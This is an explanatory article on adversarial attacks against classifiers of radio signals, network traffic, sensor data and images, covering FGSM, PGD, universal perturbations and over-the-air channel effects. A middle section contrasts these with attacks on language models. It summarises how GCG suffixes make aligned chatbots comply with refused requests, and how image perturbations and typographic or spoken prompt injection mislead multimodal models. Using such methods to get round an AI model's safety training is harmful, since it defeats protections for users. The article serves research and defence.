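# Adversarial attacks and defences for sensor, radio, network-traffic and image data

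## Background: models that read signals, packets and images

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) puts the picture in the wrong category. Similar models now work on data that people rarely look at. They identify radio transmissions, flag malicious network traffic, find pedestrians in laser scans and recognise gestures from the way a moving body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. Attackers can manipulate these inputs too, though usually by means other than editing a file.

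Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace them in *Adversarial Machine Learning* to the mid-2000s, when researchers got spam past simple filters by slightly changing the messages. The field grew quickly after 2014, once Szegedy and colleagues had shown that the best image-recognition networks of the day had the same weakness.

### From the world to a decision

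The computer-security survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describes machine-learning systems as a chain. A sensor or data store supplies the input, software processes it, the model produces an output, and a person or another system acts on that output. In a self-driving car, the chain runs from a video image to pixels, to the label "stop sign", to the brakes. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches network traffic and flags attacks. It takes in packets and groups them into flows. A flow is the sequence of packets exchanged in one network connection. If the model labels a flow as an attack, the system may block later traffic from the same address.

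A signal goes through several processing steps before it reaches the model. Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*, built a receiver that identifies a signal's modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave. The receiver's front end shifts the wave to a lower frequency. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures it at regular intervals, and a USB link carries these samples to a computer. Software cuts each run of 1,024 samples into eight overlapping windows, computes the signal's amplitude and phase, and packs these with the raw samples into a 224 by 224 by 3 array, the shape of a small colour image. One neural network extracts features from each window, and another tracks how they change between windows. The final layers classify the signal as one of nine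 modulation schemes.

With no attacker present, this receiver was right 93.48% of the time on test data, about 86% on recordings of real signals and about 80% live. Padhya and colleagues attribute the drop to echoes, motion and small frequency mismatches, so anyone testing attacks on a live receiver has to separate the errors an attacker causes from those that occur anyway.

An attacker can act almost anywhere along the chain. In front of the sensor, an attacker could put a sticker on a road sign, transmit a second radio signal on top of the legitimate one, or change the timing of packets. The sensor itself is open to signal injection, in which an attacker sends light, sound or radio energy into it so that it reports something false. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis for robots, includes sound played at a motion sensor's resonant frequency, which falsifies its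 measurement of rotation. It also includes a device spliced between a camera and its processor that rewrites frames out of reach of software integrity checks. Further along, an attacker with deeper access could corrupt the model or its output. For self-driving perception alone, *SoK* (2026) catalogues 20 attack vectors, using media that range from stickers and drones to lasers and electromagnetic interference.

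Encryption doesn't protect the early part of the chain. It can secure the link between two digital devices, but *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself. *Sensor Security* (2022) traces the problem to the transducer, which turns a physical quantity into an electrical one and responds to a fake stimulus exactly as it does to a real one. The electronics behind it then pass the result on.

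### What the model receives

Radio models usually work on I/Q samples. The receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves 90 degrees out of phase with each other, and each measurement gives a pair of numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online radio textbook, uses "quadrature" to mean this 90-degree difference. The pair gives the wave's amplitude, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, the angle of the point (I, Q) from the origin. Engineers treat it as one complex number with I as the real part and Q as the imaginary part. The network in *Deep Learning for Multi-Antenna Modulation Recognition of Radio Signals* (2026) takes a matrix with I and Q rows for each antenna. Inputs can be as small as the 2-by-128 grids of numbers in the benchmark used by *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer* (2017), where the task is to identify which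 of ten modulation schemes produced each grid.

Wi-Fi receivers produce a second kind of radio data as a by-product. The path between transmitter and receiver changes a signal's strength and phase, an effect engineers call the channel. A receiver has to estimate the channel to undo its effect. This estimate, called channel state information (CSI), is typically a grid of complex numbers with one entry for each narrow frequency band and each pair of antennas. A person walking through the room changes the signal's echoes and therefore the grid. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists gesture recognition, activity recognition and user identification among the tasks that models perform on CSI.

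Models commonly receive network traffic in one of two forms. Some take flow statistics, a row of summary numbers such as the connection's duration, the bytes sent each way and the average gap between packets. Others take the packet sequence, which lists each packet's size, direction and arrival time in order. Intrusion detection uses both forms. A perturbation to network traffic also has to be realizable, meaning that actual packets can produce it.

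A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a list of points that each have three coordinates and usually the brightness of the reflection. A car's software searches the point cloud for vehicles and pedestrians. Motion sensors in phones and drones produce a simpler time series of accelerations and rotation rates, which a phone can use to tell walking from cycling.

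Camera images are grids of pixels. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and an attacker who edits the file has to clip the altered values back into that range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The standard example of a task for image models is reading traffic signs.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output, and the perturbation is the change the attacker makes. Many definitions add that the altered input must resemble the original. Tekeste and colleagues require only that the change respect some stated constraint, which works better across data types. No person inspects raw I/Q samples, so a meaningful constraint for them is a limit on transmitted power rather than invisibility to the eye.

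An evasion attack works on a finished model through its inputs, whereas poisoning corrupts the data from which the model learns.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to query it by sending inputs and observing the outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attackers have a level of knowledge between these two extremes.

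That figure comes from a setting where the attacker can query the model, as with a commercial image-recognition service. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, point out that an attacker cannot directly query the classifier inside someone else's radio and has to infer its behaviour by monitoring transmissions. Over the air, even a white-box attacker also needs to know the channel to the receiver, because the channel alters the perturbation on its way.

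An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate, their own model for the same task, and compute the perturbation on that. If the perturbation works on the target, the attack transfers. Researchers also say an attack transfers when it was designed for one device or channel and works on another.

A targeted attack tries to cause one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Adesina and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes four modulation schemes (BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM). A targeted attacker might want it to label a 16-QAM signal as 64-QAM. Padhya's receiver confused those two even without an attack, so this target is probably easy. A high attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model errs as the attacker wants) would therefore be weaker evidence of a strong attack here than for two schemes that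 are harder to confuse.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, observes that neural networks tolerate a fair amount of noise and corruption, so a conventional sensor attack may not change the model's output. A successful attack generally has to exploit the model's weak points, which attackers usually find using the gradient.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for input x with correct label y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

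$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every input value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε.

For example, suppose a classifier takes two numbers, computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂, and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. The input (0.50, 0.36) scores 1.50 − 1.44 = 0.06, so the classifier correctly answers A. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂. Changing each number by ε = 0.01 gives (0.49, 0.37), which scores 1.47 − 1.48 = −0.01, so the answer changes to B. Neither number changed by more than 3% of its value. The direction of the changes matters, because adding 0.01 to both numbers would have lowered the score only to 0.05 and left the answer at A.

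The effect grows as the input contains more numbers. If the input had 256 of them (as in the 2-by-128 radio grid) and every weight had magnitude 3.5, the same step of 0.01 would shift the score by about 9. Random changes of plus or minus 0.01 would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear classifier. In their tests on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. For one photograph, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

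A deep network is only roughly linear, though, and the gradient at the starting point becomes a worse guide as the input moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

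Here α is the step size, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. FGSM is PGD with a single step. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has good experimental support, but they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

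The set S is normally a norm bound: the attacker may use any perturbation whose size, by some agreed measure, stays at or below ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary length of the perturbation. In the two-number example the perturbation (−0.01, +0.01) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ₂ norm of about 0.014. Image researchers often use ℓ∞ as a stand-in for visibility. Adesina and colleagues consider ℓ₂ the natural choice for radio because it accounts for the power of the perturbation, and the matching one-step attack divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking signs:

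$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_2}$$

Any such bound is an assumption about the attacker, who can violate it. For example, a sticker on a road sign exceeds a small ℓ∞ bound because it changes a few pixels by a large amount.

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, compute a fresh perturbation for each input. That is awkward when the attacker cannot know the input in advance, for instance the next stretch of someone else's transmission. A universal perturbation gets around this: it is one fixed perturbation that misleads the model on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a vector v that meets two conditions, where k(x) is the label the model gives to x:

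$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

A single perturbation v must meet two conditions. Its size cannot exceed ξ, and it must change the label on at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. The algorithm for finding v goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current v does not change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest perturbation that would move that image across the model's decision boundary, then shrinks v back within the size limit. With no pixel value changed by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network. They also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the five others tested.

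### Decibels

Radio researchers state the size of a perturbation as a ratio of powers, in decibels (dB). A ratio R is 10 · log₁₀(R) dB. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at −10 dB the first is a tenth of the second, and at −20 dB it is a hundredth. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a perturbation 20 dB below the signal still has a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the perturbation with the legitimate signal. For I/Q samples, it is the perturbation's squared ℓ₂ norm divided by the signal's. Wang and colleagues cite attacks on Wi-Fi fingerprinting, which recognises a place or device by the pattern in its CSI. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time at a PSR of around −18 dB, or about 1.6% of the signal's power. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the perturbation with background noise instead. In decibels,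 it equals the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio, so a perturbation 10 dB below a signal that is 10 dB above the noise is exactly as strong as the noise.

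## How these attacks differ from attacks on text

FGSM and PGD depend on moving an input value a small amount in a chosen direction. For example, they can change an I/Q sample from 0.50 to 0.51. A language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't move "good" a hundredth of the way towards "terrific".

Pixel values are also discrete, but they have an order, and a brightness of 120 looks almost the same as 121. An attacker can therefore treat the scale as continuous during the computation and round at the end. Token numbers, by contrast, are arbitrary labels, so tokens 120 and 121 may have nothing in common.

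An attacker can compute gradients inside a language model because the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. But a gradient step almost never lands on the embedding of a real token, and the nearest real token may lie in a very different direction from the step. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) attributes the ease of attacking image models to smooth gradients over pixels, and says that the same methods run into non-differentiable steps and broken meaning when applied to language.

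### How text attacks search

The simplest text attacks substitute words. The attacker masks each word in turn to see which ones most affect the model's output, then tries near-synonyms for an important word and keeps the most damaging one. This needs no gradient, but it can miss effective substitutions because a word that has little effect when masked sometimes has a very damaging replacement. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries candidate replacements at every position.

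Other attacks use the gradient as a guide to which swaps are worth making. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The gradient of the loss L then gives an estimate of the effect:

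$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip scores every possible swap in the text with a single gradient computation. The scores are only estimates, because a swap is a much larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partial solutions and extends each one. Against a news classifier that read text character by character, this method caused confident errors on more than 90% of articles while changing at most 10% of the characters. In one headline, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news to science and technology. Human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% to 85.71%.

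Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this kind on chatbots, relies on the gradient even less. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add a string of tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse, and optimise the string so that the reply opens with agreement. In each round, the attack uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for every position in the string. It then draws a random batch of single swaps from these shortlists, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

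GCG made Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, a similar method that picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, succeeded in 25. Two methods that optimise a continuous stand-in for the tokens succeeded in none, which is fairly direct evidence that the approach used on images doesn't carry over to text.

### Images against text in 2023

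Carlini, Nasr and colleagues compared the two kinds of input in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), a month before GCG appeared. They first tried to make language models emit toxic phrases by inserting up to 30 adversarial tokens into a conversation. The stronger of their two text attacks, ARCA, worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training. Neither attack worked more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some safety training.

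To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks on it were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test problems on GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force. ARCA solved 11.1% of them, and only 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens. A failed text attack was therefore weak evidence of the model's safety.

PGD attacks on image pixels, run for up to 500 steps, succeeded every time against models that accept pictures as well as text. The tests covered four versions of three open systems (Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter). The comparison with text attacks is somewhat lopsided, since those were limited to 30 tokens while the image attack could make changes of practically any size. Still, the image changes it found were small.

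The gap arises because a text attacker has no slope to follow to an adversarial input, not because there are too few possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10¹³⁵ strings of length 30, and plenty of them may be adversarial. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better search would break text-only models too, and GCG soon did. The design of search methods is now partly automated. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent started from more than 30 published methods and repeatedly designed, coded and tested new GCG-style attacks.

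### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Image perturbations still work on much stronger models, including ones whose internals the attacker cannot see. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used a set of open image encoders to compute perturbations intended to make a commercial model describe a different picture. They changed no pixel value by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and did not query the target models while computing the perturbations. The attack succeeded on 93% of 100 image pairs for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The threshold for success was fairly low, a caption-similarity score of 0.3. The descriptions matched all three of the target picture's keywords in only 19%, 16% and 10% of cases, respectively.

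Vulnerability also varies widely between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted image attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred image-and-text attacks better than their GPT-4.1 counterparts.

Sound is like an image in this respect. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) runs gradient descent directly on the waveform, with a cap on its amplitude. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) trained one universal perturbation that steered Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct towards chosen outputs across different recordings and speakers. They needed access only to the audio encoder, not to the language model.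 Universal text attacks need a different method. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranks the words in a training corpus by their influence and substitutes a top-ranked one.

The continuous input doesn't always win, however. Shen and colleagues attacked models that match pictures with captions, and allowed either one changed word or a change of at most 2 in each pixel value. They computed the attacks on one model and tried them on another:

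| What the attacker changed | Wrong caption for a picture | Wrong picture for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 13.91% | 18.71% |
| One word only | 20.13% | 40.38% |
| Both | 33.83% | 53.00% |

Changing a single word did more damage here than changing the pixels. But the pixel limit of 2 is very tight, an eighth of the one Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used, and the sizes of pixel and word changes can't be compared directly. With a looser limit, the pixel changes might well do more damage.

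Models that can read text in images or understand speech can also be attacked without gradients, by putting a misleading message into the picture or soundtrack. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), instructions written into pet photographs worked better than transferred gradient perturbations and took far less computation. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) gave models the same false answer to questions about videos in three ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose that answer 57% of the time when it appeared as on-screen text, 54% when it was part of the prompt and 43% when it was spoken. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prompt was most effective, at 47%. Without an attack, both models chose that answer only about 10% of the time.

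These messages work because of what they mean, so they have no obvious equivalent against a modulation classifier, which doesn't process language. PandaGPT, an older model, barely reacted to the spoken version, and Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition rather than robustness. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers have tested a large share of attacks on image-and-text models and far fewer on audio or video.

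### What counts as a small change, and who would notice

For text, a small change is one that preserves meaning, and the number of edits is a poor measure of that. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review is a one-word edit, but a sentiment classifier should change its answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With these limits, they found 41 adversarial examples using one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

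Changes to sensor and network data can be measured without relying on a reader's judgment, for example by transmitted power for radio, or by added bytes and milliseconds of delay for network traffic. Larger changes also have practical drawbacks for the attacker, since extra power needs a stronger transmitter and delay slows the attacker's own connection. For camera images, the limit is usually how visible the change is.

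Who might notice an attack depends on the situation as much as on the type of data. GCG strings look like nonsense to people (*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, 2025). That hardly matters when an attacker types one into their own chatbot session, but it matters more when the string is in an email that someone else will open. Making an attack harder to notice can also make it less effective. When Chen and Ghadiyaram made the false speech hard for most people to detect, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rate of choosing the planted answer rose only from 18.3% to 25.1%, compared with about 61% at the normal attack volume.

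A radio receiver can detect unexpected power or a rise in decoding errors. Network operators have logs and alarms. A driver may see a strange sticker on a sign, but probably not a brief laser flash outside the visible range.

### From the model's numbers back to a real object

Someone attacking a chatbot usually types the exact characters that the software will turn into tokens. A radio attacker can affect the receiver's samples only by transmitting a wave. Attackers using text also lose this direct control when their text reaches the model indirectly. *SARSteer* (2025) found that GCG strings became less effective once a speech synthesiser had read them aloud to an audio model.

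*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty in general terms. The problem space contains real objects z, such as programs, sounds or packet flows. A feature mapping φ turns each object into a vector of numbers x = φ(z), which is the model's input and a point in feature space. An ordinary gradient attack finds a perturbation δ* in feature space. The attacker must then find a real object with features x + δ*. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it may have many solutions or none.

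Suppose a classifier takes three statistics of a flow as input: 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet. A gradient attack might raise the average to 600 and leave the other two unchanged. No such flow exists, because the average is the total divided by the count. The attacker can pad the packets to reach an average of 600, but the total then rises to 6,000.

That unplanned extra 1,000 bytes is what Pierazzi and colleagues call a side-effect feature, written η. It can push the classifier's score in either direction. The attacker's real task is to find a sequence of changes T to the object that minimises

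$$f_t(\varphi(T(z))) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta)$$

where f_t is negative exactly when the classifier gives the label t that the attacker wants.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack requires a perturbation that works in feature space. Such a perturbation isn't sufficient by itself, but it is if the attacker also knows changes to the object that can produce every permitted combination of feature values, as someone editing an image file does. A high success rate on a table of flow statistics therefore doesn't show how many of the attacks could be carried out with real traffic.

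The difficulty varies with φ. For images, audio and text embeddings, the mapping is differentiable, so the gradient at least indicates how to change the input. For software, it is neither differentiable nor invertible, so the attacker has to search among real modifications. Pierazzi and colleagues did this with Android malware by transplanting pieces of harmless apps into it, behind conditions that are never true when the program runs. Each piece brought other code with it, so they first inserted the pieces into a minimal app to measure the side effects.

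Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, inserted instructions into compiled programs and faced much the same search problem as a text attacker. A common processor family has 3,684 instruction variants, too many to try at every position, so they represented instructions as embeddings and concentrated their search on instructions whose embeddings were close to those that had already helped the attack.

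Any attack on real objects has to satisfy four kinds of constraint in this framework. Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives ordinary filtering and clean-up, and plausibility means that the object passes inspection. Pierazzi and colleagues applied them to text and to printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, among other cases. They carry over to radio and packets as follows:

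| Constraint | Radio signal | Packet flow | Camera scene | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Change one's own transmission, or add a second wave to someone else's, within limits of power and bandwidth | Pad, split, delay or add packets on the attacker's side of the connection | Print, paint or project a pattern, using colours the equipment can produce | Replace, insert or delete characters and words |
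| Preserved semantics | The intended receiver can still decode the message, if the attacker needs it to | The connection works and still carries out its original purpose | People still recognise the sign or the face | A reader takes the same meaning from it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Survives filtering, resampling and automatic gain control | Survives reassembly and firewalls that rewrite unusual packets | Survives resizing, compression and changes in light, distance and angle | Survives spelling correction and clean-up of odd characters |
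| Plausibility | Power and spectrum look normal to a monitor | Sizes and timings suit the protocol | Looks like decoration, dirt or an ordinary object | Reads like something a person would write |

Not every attack has to meet the requirement in every row. A jammer meant only to confuse a classifier, for example, may not need to send a signal that anyone can decode. Published attacks also often fall short on the preprocessing requirement. The eyeglass frames depended on particular lighting and camera distance, and an audio attack in the same comparison survived MP3 compression but not playback through the air.

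### Network traffic lies in between

Packets resemble text in that an attacker adds or removes whole units under strict rules. These rules are stricter than grammar, because a computer discards a packet with a wrong checksum, while a language model still processes an ungrammatical sentence. Some packet fields are arbitrary labels, as tokens are. Port numbers 443 and 444 are adjacent but identify different services, so a gradient step from one to the other is meaningless.

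Packet timing, unlike text, can be changed by small amounts. An attacker can delay a packet by 3.1 milliseconds or 3.2, and a classifier that uses the gaps between packets provides a usable gradient for choosing the delay. These changes are mostly limited to adding delay, since a sender cannot send data that doesn't exist yet, and long delays cause the connection to time out. Packet sizes, like pixel values, are whole numbers, but 500 and 501 bytes are nearly the same, so rounding does little harm. A traffic attacker can therefore use gradients to choose delays and padding, but needs a discrete search to decide how many packets to send and in what order.

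## Radio signals: small transmissions that mislead a classifier

The modulation of a radio signal is usually known in advance at the intended receiver. Someone who intercepts the signal has to identify the modulation before recovering any bits, and a jammer that reacts only to certain kinds of signal also has to identify it. Automatic modulation classification began as a military technique for this purpose. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) also lists civilian uses, such as finding illegal transmitters and optimising mobile networks.

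An attacker may be someone trying to disrupt a spectrum monitor or to keep a transmitter from being identified. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, distinguish attacks by where the perturbation enters. An attacker with direct access adds it to the classifier's input, so transmission doesn't distort it. A transmitter can add it to its own signal but must keep the message readable. Attacking from a separate device is hardest, because the perturbation reaches the receiver over a different channel from the signal and with different timing.

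### The first attack on a modulation classifier

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) gave the attacker direct access. They attacked VT-CNN2, a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it on half of RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals in 11 modulation schemes. Each input is 128 I/Q pairs, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) ranges from −20 to 18 dB.

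A one-step gradient attack spends its whole power budget on every input, even where much less would do. Sadeghi and Larsson instead looked for the smallest perturbation that works. For each wrong label c, their attack computes the gradient as if c were correct and moves against it, which makes the classifier more likely to answer c:

$$r_c = -\varepsilon_c \, \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, c)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, c) \rVert_2}$$

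The attack finds the step size ε_c by bisection. It first tries half the permitted maximum, then a quarter if the label changed or three quarters if it didn't, and so on. Ten halvings locate the required size to within a thousandth of the maximum. The attack repeats this for every wrong label and uses the label that needed the smallest step.

Sadeghi and Larsson also introduced two measures of perturbation strength, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), where PNR = PSR × SNR. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB, or a PSR of −10 dB at an SNR of 10 dB), VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal at each of the three SNRs tested. Perturbations ten times weaker than the noise still reduced its accuracy considerably.

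Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation nearly imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB. This threshold is a little generous, because a perturbation as strong as the noise doubles the background power, and a receiver that tracks its noise level could notice the 3 dB rise.

Random noise also makes a classifier fail if there is enough of it, so an attack should be compared with noise of equal power. Flowers and colleagues ran FGSM against a similar network and, at a PSR of −10 dB, pushed its accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to reduce accuracy as much. They also found that a longer input makes a classifier more accurate on clean signals but more vulnerable to attack. Of three versions, the one with the longest input (512 samples) was the most accurate without an attack and the least accurate once the PSR rose above −15 dB.

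### One perturbation for every signal

The bisection attack needs the exact input in advance, which an attacker on the air doesn't have. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore built a universal perturbation using principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of data points varies most. They computed the gradient for each of a set of sample signals, scaled it to length 1 and stacked the results as the rows of a matrix X. Then they took the first principal direction v₁ and scaled it to the permitted size:

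$$X = U\Sigma V^{T}, \qquad r = p_{\max}\, v_1$$

The method works to the extent that different signals share directions in which a small change misleads the classifier. With 50 sample signals it took 0.3 seconds, against 20 to 30 seconds for the image-based algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and it fooled VT-CNN2 more often. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, it cut the classifier's accuracy by half. Gaussian noise of the same power reduced accuracy far less.

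The attacker also didn't need VT-CNN2 itself, because a perturbation computed on a surrogate, a plain fully connected network, worked almost as well. The perturbation's timing didn't matter much. If an attacker repeats the perturbation in a loop, a receiver that starts its window at an arbitrary moment records the same pattern with its end moved to the front. Sadeghi and Larsson found these circularly shifted versions nearly as damaging as the original, a property they call shift invariance.

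The principal-component method was still in use in 2025, when *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* tested a new classifier against an attack based on it, alongside FGSM and PGD. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) proposes a defence specifically against universal perturbations. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) proposes a defence that cleans the signal before classification.

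### Why the perturbation fails over the air

All of these perturbations went straight into the classifier's input. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated an attacker who has to transmit. The receiver then records

$$r = H_{tr}\,x + H_{ar}\,\delta + n$$

where x is the legitimate signal as transmitted, δ is the perturbation as transmitted and n is noise. H_tr describes the channel from the transmitter to the receiver, and H_ar the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Each is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies every sample by one complex number, which changes the sample's strength and rotates its phase.

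An attacker can offset the weakening by transmitting at higher power, but the rotation can defeat an attack at any power. Suppose the classifier's loss rises fastest when a certain sample moves to the right in the I/Q plane, and the attacker sends a perturbation of (0.10, 0). If the channel rotates it by 60 degrees, it arrives as (0.05, 0.087). Only the first component raises the loss, so the attack loses half its effect. A rotation of 90 degrees removes the first-order effect entirely, and one of 180 degrees makes the perturbation push the classifier towards the right answer. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, a weak perturbation designed without accounting for the channel barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

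If the attacker knows the channel, there are several ways to compensate. Let d be the perturbation that the attacker wants the receiver to record, h_j the channel's effect on sample j, and h_j* its complex conjugate, which has the same strength and the opposite rotation. Kim and colleagues compared three rules for what to transmit:

$$\text{Channel inversion:} \quad \delta_j = \alpha\,\frac{d_j}{h_j}$$

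$$\text{Minimum mean squared error:} \quad \delta_j = \frac{\gamma\, h_j^{*} d_j}{\lvert h_j \rvert^2 + \lambda}$$

$$\text{Maximum received power:} \quad \delta_j = \alpha\, h_j^{*} d_j$$

The factor α scales the transmission to the power budget. Channel inversion delivers a perturbation of the right shape, but it uses most of its power on the samples that the channel weakens most. For two samples with h = (1, 0.1), a desired perturbation with equal parts in both, and a total power of 1, inversion transmits about (0.10, 0.995), and the receiver records (0.10, 0.10). The maximum-power rule transmits (0.995, 0.10), and the receiver records (0.995, 0.01). This doesn't match the desired shape, but if both samples matter equally to the classifier, the total perturbation is about 1.0 instead of 0.2.

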